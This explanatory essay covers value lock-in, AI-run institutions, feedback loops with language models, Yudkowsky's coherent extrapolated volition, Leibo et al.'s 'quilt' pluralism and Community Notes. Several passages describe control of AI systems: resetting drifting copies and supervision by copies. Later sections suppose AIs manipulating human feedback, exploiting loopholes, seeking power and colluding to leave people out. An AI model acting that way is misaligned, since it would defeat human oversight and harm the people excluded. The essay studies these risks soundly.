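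To check for this kind of drift, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original mind and give them the same evidence in different orders. If the copies rejected the new interpretation, or if their answers depended on the order, the institution could reset the experienced system to an earlier state. Copies that knew less about merged minds could also supervise the systems that studied such minds. If doubts remained, the institution could forbid the troublesome line of thought or, at the extreme, stop all progress in philosophy and technology.

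These methods can turn a goal into a dogma. A system may change its view because of a flaw in its reasoning, or because it has found a good argument against the goal. An institution that resets the system in both cases will never find out that the goal was a mistake.

The institution would also have to survive disasters and rivals. AI systems don't need food, so they could outlast an asteroid strike or volcanic eruption that blocked the sun if they had a source of energy other than sunlight. They could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, so a strike or mutiny by humans would have little effect. The institution would still have to stop people from building very destructive weapons or leaving to found a rival power in space.

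A world authority may eventually be able to afford to watch everyone. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022, renting computing power comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, assigning an AI guard to each of the world's eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. If the price fell a thousandfold, the cost would be less than 1% of that output. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, so a thousandfold drop could take about 12 to 39 years if the trend continued. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution could probably manage with much less surveillance.

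### How likely this is

Finnveden and colleagues are confident that an institution could store its goals and defend itself against disruption, but less sure that it could keep its AI systems loyal. They think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens. They estimate only what AGI would make feasible, not how likely anyone is to attempt it.

The most obvious objection is that nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI system a goal reliably. They reply that a dominant institution would need only human-level systems and could use slow, expensive methods to test them, because it would have no competitors. They expect that if AI developers failed to solve the problem in time, AI systems with unintended goals would end up ruling the world, perhaps permanently.

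Copying also gives less protection than the figures above imply. If the designers misunderstood the goal, all nine copies would share that misunderstanding and vote for it unanimously. Using different designs would help, but designs that differ enough to catch one another's mistakes may also disagree about the goal.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson objects that even a power that ruled Earth would face competition from aliens in about a billion years, so its rule would not last forever. This is a fair objection to the word "forever", but a billion years of bad government would still be a catastrophe.

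People might gradually adopt a goal they could never revise, even if few would choose one outright. If AGI made society change very quickly, leaders might first want enough stability to survive the next few decades. Once they had paid for surveillance and reliable AI systems, extending that stability to a thousand years might cost little more.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists other developments that could have very long-lasting effects, including a global concentration of power, immortality and the widespread design of new beings. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill considers these fairly likely within our lifetimes but is "not very confident" they will occur.

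Some permanence may be desirable. An authority could make basic rights and regular elections permanent but leave voters free to change everything else. Voters could then abandon a goal that had turned out badly. But if the founders had designed the voting system badly, later generations might be unable to fix it.

### Lock-in through language models

Even if no authority plans it, a society could also lose its ability to revise its views. Companies train language models partly on what people write and prefer. The models' advice then shapes people's opinions, which become training data for later models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this loop could entrench false beliefs.

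In the mathematical model, many users and one AI adviser try to estimate the same quantity, such as the height of a river. The users take measurements and report their estimates to the AI, along with how confident they are. The AI combines these reports with its own measurements and sends back the result. The users mistakenly treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, even though it already includes their estimates, so they count the same evidence again each time the cycle repeats.

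Suppose the AI gives each user's confidence a weight of λ₁, each user gives the AI's confidence a weight of λ₂, and there are n users. After one trip round the loop, the users' earlier confidence comes back multiplied by:

n × λ₁ × λ₂

If the result is less than 1, the echo fades and new measurements lead everyone to the truth. If it is more than 1, the echo grows exponentially, new measurements accumulate too slowly to correct it, and the group becomes certain of a wrong value. With 100 users, the result is exactly 1 if both weights are 0.1, so lock-in can occur even if people and the AI discount each other's confidence by nearly 90%.

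This threshold is less alarming than it looks because the AI in the model adds up its users' confidence, which makes lock-in easier as the group grows. If the AI gave each of the 100 users a weight of 0.01, lock-in would occur only if users trusted the AI's confidence more than their own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to reduce this kind of trust as groups get larger.

The theorem also doesn't show how wrong the group will be. If 10,000 users make independent errors of about 10 centimetres, the group may settle within a few millimetres of the truth. The risk of a large error is greater if everyone starts with the same error, or if the river rises later, which the model doesn't include. In that second case, the group would be too confident to respond to new measurements.

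Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 artificial people, all played by a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. These agents held opinions on four controversial questions from Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, that had read all their opinions. Diversity of opinion fell on all four questions, and each group ended up near one extreme. On one question, the average opinion on a 0-to-1 scale moved from near the middle to about 0.9 after 200 rounds. But the agents shared one model and were told how much to trust the authority. They also never received new evidence, so the simulation couldn't show whether evidence would have changed their minds.

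The researchers then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models over about a year. They grouped the ideas in users' messages into a tree, with specific ideas at the ends of the branches and general themes nearer the trunk. Diversity was high if two ideas picked at random usually belonged to distant branches. The main analysis covered ideas about morality, politics and religion.

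| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Trend over time in conversations with GPT-4 | Diversity fell |
| Trend over time in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo | Diversity rose |
| Change in the trend at three model updates | Turned downward each time |
| Effect of updates on the most active 1% of users | Downward, but could be chance (p = 0.07) |

The changes in trend at the updates are the best evidence for the hypothesis, because most other influences on users should change gradually. But there were only three updates, and the result for one of them was weaker on some other measures of diversity. A new version can also differ in style and ability, which might change what people use it for. The models date from 2023 and early 2024. A fall in diversity is also not yet lock-in. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and want experiments that randomly assign people to different chatbots.

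### Uniform advice and loss of control

If different models give similar advice, switching between them will do little to break the loop. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked each of 25 language models 50 times to write a metaphor about time. The answers formed two main clusters, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. This similarity does little harm in itself, and it doesn't show that users' beliefs are becoming more alike, but it suggests that a market with many competing models can offer less variety than their number implies.

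*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control even if no AI system gains it. To keep control, people have to be able to change their goals. They also need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which cybernetics researchers call requisite variety.

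Uniform advice could reduce that capacity. Suppose all ten towns on the river have their own councils and budgets but use the same model to plan their flood defences, and the model overlooks groundwater. Water will rise through cellar floors in all ten, and no town will have tried a defence that the others can copy. A world authority that required its regions to use different models might preserve more variety than independent towns that all bought the most popular one.

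### Permanent divisions between groups

Independent groups can also make their differences permanent. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of groups that send settlers into space in many directions until they can no longer coordinate. If the groups later wanted a common rule, they could not agree on one or enforce it, so their fragmentation would be locked in.

A group might also fix its members' values. Parents could design children who cannot doubt the family's religion, or adults could alter their own minds so that they never want to leave. The right to leave would then not protect them, because they would not want to use it. Bostrom suggests that advanced beings might even be able to commit permanently to an alliance and prove that they had.

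Early advantages could also last. According to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, the first country or company to collect resources in space might gain access to a billion times as much energy as Earth receives from sunlight, and could then dominate its rivals without fighting them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider whether we should expect humanity to agree on a single goal. If everyone with power would eventually discover what is good and want to pursue it, even a world dictator might produce an excellent future. AI advisers could help by correcting the factual mistakes and reasoning errors that cause many present disagreements.

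They still doubt that people will converge. Most people value health and wealth today, partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. As technology lets people pursue their ultimate goals more directly, those goals may turn out to differ greatly. Similarly, two people who each walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles.

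A world authority that chose one goal would probably choose something that many thoughtful people would reject. If there is an objective moral truth, it may be so strange that people who learn it don't want to act on it. If there isn't, people with different starting points have little reason to reach the same conclusions.

Trade may do better than agreement. Suppose there are 1,000 galaxies to divide, and 99% of people want a comfortable life in the Milky Way while 1% want to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy beings. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the minority takes the other 999 galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. But if both groups want as many galaxies as possible for incompatible purposes, trade achieves little, and dividing the galaxies in proportion to the groups' numbers gives the minority only ten.

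The possibility of such bargains is one reason MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the most pessimistic estimates of the future. MacAskill once estimated that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be, but he now puts it at 5% to 10%.

Bargaining works best if many people have power. Suppose one person in a thousand would recognise and support the best use of the galaxies. If ten people chosen at random control the world, there is only a 1% chance that at least one of them is such a person. If 10,000 people share control, at least one almost certainly is. But these people also need protection from the majority, which might ban something that only they value.

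Groups also have more chances to threaten one another in a world with many powers. A group that doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless animal lovers hand over resources. Suppose groups spend 1% of the world's resources on carrying out threats, and each unit spent this way does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent elsewhere does good. The harm would then slightly outweigh all the good produced by the other 99%. An authority that could prevent such threats would be very valuable, but MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that groups with different values would accept one or that it would last.

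A bargain may be easier to reach while people are still fairly poor by future standards, because many would be satisfied with comfort and safety and might give up distant galaxies for little in return. Once they have all the comfort they want, they may start to care about owning more galaxies. An early bargain could satisfy more people, but they would make it before they knew much about what they were giving up.

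Advanced AI might make these contracts impossible to break. This would protect a small group from stronger neighbours, but also bind people born millions of years later to a division they had no part in making. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests delaying large-scale use of resources in space and restricting early claims to them. The parties could also agree to reopen the division at fixed intervals. However, the minority in the example could then lose its 999 galaxies at the first review, so it might refuse to give up the Milky Way on those terms.

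## What values advanced AI should serve

An AI system able to run a world authority would need instructions for when people want different things. In 2004, AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that such a system should predict what people would want if they knew more and thought further, then act where those wishes agree. In 2025, a group of researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, argued that AI should instead follow the norms of the place where people use it and let institutions manage disagreements.

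### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond. Fred thinks it is in box A and asks for that box, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not his volition, which is Yudkowsky's word for what Fred would choose if he weren't mistaken.

The AI would model people's minds and predict how their wishes would change if they:

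1. **Knew more.** Fred would learn where the diamond is.
2. **Thought faster.** With another week to think, he might find a much simpler way to get what he wants.
3. **Were more the people they wished they were.** Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing. The AI would give more weight to the belief.
4. **Had grown up farther together.** The AI would predict how people would influence one another, not what each would conclude alone in a cell.

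The AI would then look for wishes that many people would share. It would consider how strong a wish is as well as how many people hold it, so a firm, consistent preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. A wish counts for less if the AI can't predict it reliably, if it is inconsistent, or if the person today would find it hard to understand.

The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand. Yudkowsky thinks the AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

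Where people's wishes diverge, the AI would leave their options open. In Yudkowsky's later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, nearly everyone would object to being turned into paperclips, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should therefore protect people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings. If it found almost no agreement on anything, it should shut down safely rather than guess.

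The proposal has a single shared objective, but it could produce a pluralist world. Yudkowsky imagines a few background rules that everyone can understand, with individuals deciding the rest. This is only a guess, because the AI's first job would be to work out its own replacement. Depending on people's extrapolated wishes, that could be a different AI, a constitution or no AI at all.

Two days after writing the essay, Yudkowsky declared part of it obsolete. He had come to think that his rules for balancing people's wishes might make the original design too hard to replace, because people would have to compromise with each other to drop the requirement to compromise.

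### Reasons not to write the values down

Yudkowsky argues against giving an AI a short list of moral principles, as many people would prefer, because humans have hundreds of motives. If programmers copied ten of them perfectly, the AI would ignore all the others, and it might keep people safe by taking away their freedom.

The programmers could also be wrong about morality. Slavery once seemed normal to many people, and some present customs may look as bad in a few centuries as slavery does now. Arbital imagines ancient Greeks building a superintelligence and telling it to maximise glorious deaths in battle. They would have done better to have it find out what they would value if they knew more.

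Yudkowsky also wants a method that enemies could accept. He asks what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who were building such a system and feared making a mistake. He would not want them to write in their religion, any more than they would want him to write in his atheism. Each side might advise the other to extrapolate everyone's wishes, since each expects humanity to end up agreeing with its views. Similarly, two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree to let experiments decide.

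All this makes extrapolation a strong protection against dogma, at least in theory. But Yudkowsky won't include even a list of basic rights, because he thinks he would get at least three out of ten wrong. He admits that if 80% of people turned out to be selfish after extrapolation, they might allow the torture of artificial beings or deny the other 20% a vote.

His main safeguard is a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. A judge can prevent a disaster, but may also reject a good future because it looks strange. Someone from 1800 might have rejected the year 2000 after seeing an interracial marriage.

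### Whether wishes converge, and who interprets them

As people learn more, they may develop new interests that they don't share with one another. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve a puzzle about a mathematical game. The hunter might care about the puzzle after years of study, but it is hard to say that he wanted to solve it all along.

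Yudkowsky replies that many disagreements come from factual mistakes, and that hatreds tend to cancel out. Two nations that hate each other have conflicting wishes, while the wishes of people who love everyone reinforce each other. But a hatred that most nations share, such as contempt for a small minority, would also be reinforced, and the AI would have to rely on people outgrowing it.

Leibo and colleagues (2025) add that long chains of abstract reasoning are fragile. If an extrapolation took 20 independent steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be only 36%. Yudkowsky's own advice about friends supports this concern. He says that people shouldn't act on a guess about a friend's deeper wishes if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people guess badly and like to meddle. But he thinks a superintelligence calls for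 different precautions.

The builders would also have great influence. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky says that they should not directly impress their own values on the AI, but he accepts that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Somebody also has to define "knew more" and "the people we wished we were", and those definitions could affect the result. A religious man who studied biology for ten years and then theology might end up with different beliefs from one who studied theology first.

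Someone must also decide whose wishes count and how much, the problem of weights that Harsanyi's theorem left open. Yudkowsky would count all living people equally because the rule is simple and includes everyone who could complain. A reader on Arbital objected that others could argue for including the dead, future generations or animals. The reader also said that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, which might cause the conflict the proposal is meant to avoid.

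Yudkowsky later suggested giving the people who contributed to the project a check on the result. The AI would predict whether they would approve, after extrapolation, of the result of combining everyone's wishes. If not, it would try again without the parts of people's wishes that would lead them to ignore others if they had unlimited power. If the contributors would reject that version too, the AI would shut down. This might prevent a disaster, but it gives the builders and their supporters a veto that nobody else has.

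In 2023 Yudkowsky also conceded that Thomas Cederborg had pointed out a serious flaw in one way of combining people's wishes. In this method, people negotiate, and if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person decides everything. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If negotiation fails, the 1% chance of hell slightly outweighs the 99% chance of a good future. As in the earlier example of threats between groups, the 1% could therefore demand everything in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who might miss this problem, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to carry out his proposal. By then he also thought the proposal was too difficult a goal for the first superintelligent AI, which he thought should do some limited task instead.

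### Society as a patchwork quilt

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that reasonable people with enough time and information would eventually agree. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. Centuries of discussion have not settled whether each person has a soul, which most Christians believe and Buddhists traditionally deny.

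The quilt metaphor comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing many different pieces together. In the paper, the pieces are communities with their own values, and the stitches are courts, parliaments, traffic laws and habits of compromise. People who don't share values may still obey the same court because they think its procedure is fair, fear punishment, benefit from the system or are used to it.

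A community maintains its norms through sanctions, which can be approval as well as disapproval or punishment. People learn what is appropriate from these reactions, often without knowing why a rule exists. Since a community may punish people for breaking pointless rules just as it does for breaking vital ones, its members often can't tell which rules are vital.

Even rules with no direct benefit can be useful. In a simulation that Raphael Köster and colleagues published in 2022, artificial foragers could punish one another for eating forbidden berries. They learned to enforce a ban on poisonous berries better when the rules also banned a harmless kind, because this gave them more practice at punishing violations. Removing every rule without an obvious purpose might therefore weaken the enforcement of rules that matter.

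Leibo and colleagues want AI to learn norms in a similar way. Their programme has four parts:

- **Contextual grounding.** The AI gets information about its surroundings, such as the region, people's social roles and local holidays.
- **Community customisation.** Communities shape the norms of the AI they use, within limits that apply to the whole society.
- **Continual adaptation.** The AI keeps learning from approval and disapproval after its release.
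- **Polycentric governance.** Users, app developers, platforms and regulators each have authority over some questions.

A company could build one general model with basic safety limits, and other developers could adapt it. An assistant for comedy writers could make jokes that would be out of place in technical support. Without information about the setting, developers have to make every answer bland enough for the least tolerant one. But gathering this information can threaten privacy, so the programme would also need safeguards such as keeping personal data on the user's device.

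### One diagnosis in two hospitals

Suppose an old man has a few months to live, and his son asks the hospital's AI assistant not to tell his father. At North Hospital, most people think a patient should be the first to hear such news. At South Hospital, families usually hear it first and decide how much to tell the patient.

Under the quilt proposal, North's assistant would refuse the son's request and help the doctor explain the diagnosis to the father. South's assistant would discuss the diagnosis with the son and avoid raising it with the father. Both would have to obey national law, which might require an honest answer to any patient who asks directly. If South's patients began to complain about not being told their diagnoses, South's assistant would change its behaviour.

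An AI following extrapolated volition would start with the reasons for these customs. Some families at South may keep quiet because they think bad news makes people die sooner. If they are wrong, they might change their minds after seeing the evidence. Others may believe that a loving family should carry the burden, and no medical fact would change that belief. Suppose the AI predicts that 97% of people in both communities would oppose lying to a patient who sincerely wants the truth, but would split evenly on whether to tell a patient who hasn't asked. It would prevent the lies and let patients and hospitals decide what to do when a patient hasn't asked.

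In this case, the two proposals lead to similar behaviour. They would differ if the law allowed the lie and nearly everyone at South currently supported it. South's assistant would then lie to the father, while the extrapolating AI would stop the lie based on a prediction that nobody at South could check. If the prediction was right, the AI would save patients from a custom that their own community would later regret, but if it was wrong, the AI would have overruled the community by mistake.

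Neither proposal makes every case easy. If the father grew up near South but is a patient at North, knowing the context doesn't settle whose norms apply. He may say that he doesn't want to know, then be angry when he finds out. Extrapolating his wishes may not make them consistent.

### Rewarding agreement between groups

The quilt depends on institutions that help groups cooperate across their differences. The economist Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, have tried to design some. Weyl (2022), in *Why I Am a Pluralist*, sets out five principles:

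1. Institutions should recognise groups as well as individuals.
2. A group should decide matters that mainly concern it.
3. Neutral rules should govern dealings between groups.
4. Support from several different groups should count for more than equal support from one.
5. The list of recognised groups should change as society does.

Weyl thinks people who defend diversity should still look for rough agreement on common goals. *Collaborative Technology and Democracy*, a chapter of *Plurality*, the book he and Tang led, proposes letting each community judge the gains from cooperation by its own standards.

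One statistical argument for the fourth principle is that agreement across political camps is better evidence than agreement within one, because people in the same camp often read the same sources and make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three camps judges a claim as a bloc, has a 70% chance of being right and makes its mistakes independently of the others. If true and false claims are equally common, a claim with 60 supporters from one camp has a 70% chance of being true. If the 60 supporters are split evenly among the three camps, the chance is about 93%.

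The best-known system of this kind is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Plurality's *Augmented Deliberation* calls it the largest attempt to connect divided groups online. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and others rate whether the notes are helpful. At first, X showed notes with a high enough share of positive ratings, but it later switched to a "bridging" algorithm based on agreement between people who usually disagree.

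Twitter's researchers published the basic formula in 2022:

predicted rating = μ + g + h + v × w

Here μ is the average rating across all notes, g is how generous the rater is, and h is how helpful the note is after allowing for viewpoints. The rater's viewpoint is v and the note's slant is w. The algorithm finds the values that best fit past ratings, without labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. It penalises large values of h more than those of v or w, so it explains a high rating by shared viewpoint where it can. In the published version, X shows a note if h is above about 0.4.

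Suppose μ is 0.2, every rater has average generosity, and viewpoints are +1 for one camp and −1 for the other. Ignoring the penalties, two notes might score like this:

| Note | Helpful, say 900 raters in camp 1 | Helpful, say 100 raters in camp 2 | All raters | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 90% | 10% | 82% | 0.3 |
| Bridging | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.5 |

The partisan note gets more positive ratings, but only the second would appear.

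### How well Community Notes works

Several results are encouraging. *Community Notes* (2025) cites research that notes rated helpful tend to be accurate, at least in some fields, and *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites evidence that people reshare a post less after a note appears on it. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) studies the volunteers themselves and links lower polarisation to the switch away from majority rule.

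But the system misses a lot. *Community Notes* describes a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has often criticised X. According to the report, 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation never got enough agreement to appear. Other research found that notes usually arrive too late to slow a false post while it is spreading fastest. These problems are partly due to the design, which requires agreement that takes time and is hardest to get on the most divisive subjects.

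Agreement may also not last. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) points out that most research follows a note only until it first appears. After that, people may vote it down because it embarrasses their side, whether or not it is accurate.

A single scale of viewpoints can also be too simple. *Two Fault Lines* asks whether the algorithm overlooks a second kind of disagreement. If it does, a note could unite left and right but still divide people in another way. The paper also points out that small language communities may have too few raters to produce agreement across camps.

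*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes a related method for choosing which posts people see. A language model estimated each political post's value to an average Republican and an average Democrat, and the system used posts that scored at least 3 with both. This is faster than waiting for ratings, but the designers had not systematically checked the model's estimates. The method resembles extrapolated volition on a small scale, because a machine predicts what two groups would approve of and its builders decide how it makes the prediction.

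Weyl considers further objections to pluralist institutions, including that their rules may be too complicated for people to trust and that experts could design supposedly neutral rules that favour themselves. He suggests starting with trials in cities, companies and online communities. He also acknowledges that if a system rewards agreement between strangers, friends have a reason to hide their friendship, but replies that social ties are too valuable for most people to give up. This is persuasive for ties to a church or a trade union, but a volunteer on X can pretend to belong to the other camp just by rating a few dozen notes differently.

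Rewarding agreement also doesn't guarantee justice. Two large groups can agree to mistreat a small third one, and an algorithm that measures only the distance between the large groups would score their agreement as a success.

### Unjust norms and new situations

The quilt proposal has the same difficulty with local customs. A community could train its AI to treat women as inferior or to help hide abuse. Leibo and colleagues deny being relativists, who think no moral standard is better than another. Under their proposal, communities would have to respect the wider society's limits, and many societies already condemn extreme acts such as war crimes. Leibo and colleagues defend these limits as practical ways to keep the peace, not as moral truths.

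This answer is incomplete, because a society can be peaceful and unjust for a long time. The quilt proposal uses the American federal government's forced desegregation of schools to show that people may obey a law they dislike, but for years the peaceful course had been to leave segregation alone. Somebody had to decide that equal treatment was worth the conflict, and the proposal doesn't explain how to make that decision.

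It also treats standards of evidence as norms that vary between communities. If people at South Hospital thought that a herb cured cancer, it is unclear whether their assistant should contradict them. Leibo and colleagues distinguish disagreements that better information might resolve from disagreements about values, which suggests that the assistant should contradict them. But an AI that learned from approval alone would learn to endorse the herb. Communities with separate assistants could then fragment by losing a shared basis for checking facts.

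Local norms may not cover new situations. If an AI could predict from a blood test that a healthy person would die in five years, neither hospital would have a custom about whether to tell them. Continual adaptation would help if the first mistakes were small and people could react to them, but not if a mistake killed everyone or could never be undone. Extrapolation, which Yudkowsky sums up as "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now," is meant to deal with such cases in advance.

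### AI systems stronger than the institutions around them

Norms and sanctions restrain people partly because nobody is strong enough to ignore everyone else. Leibo and colleagues recognise that a powerful AI might manipulate people's feedback or disregard it. They want decentralised feedback that becomes stronger under attack, and institutions that stop any person, company or AI from dominating the rest. These are sensible aims, but they offer no design that would achieve them against a much more capable opponent.

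Tang proposes keeping each AI system small. Tang calls such systems *kami*, after the spirits of Japanese Shinto, many of which belong to a particular place. In cancer research, one kami might simulate how proteins fold and another might pass results between laboratories. Each would have a fixed purpose and budget rather than the open-ended goal of curing cancer.

Critics doubt that the limits would last. An AI that pursues long-term goals and seeks power will tend to gain power over those that don't, so the limits would also have to bind every later system that an AI helped build. A very capable system could also find loopholes that the rules' authors had not foreseen. Having many systems might not protect people either. The AIs could bargain to combine their goals and might leave people out because people would have little to offer them.

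Defenders of Tang's approach reply that nobody knows how quickly this would happen. Updating one enormous model may take so much energy that many specialised ones work better. Society could also give AI systems a reason to cooperate by sharing its pooled knowledge only with those that follow the rules. This could work as long as the systems need that knowledge and people can tell whether they are complying. Valencia's farmers obey their water court partly because they can't get water without the canal, and an AI system that could produce the knowledge itself would have less reason to follow the rules.

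Yudkowsky's proposal does not avoid this problem, because it needs a superintelligence that reliably follows a very complicated goal. He wrote in 2004 that the builders' intentions won't affect the outcome until someone solves that technical problem. His later advice to begin with an AI that does one limited task is close to what Tang wants at first. But Yudkowsky would use the extra time to prepare an AI that could act for all of humanity, while Tang would continue to keep each system small.
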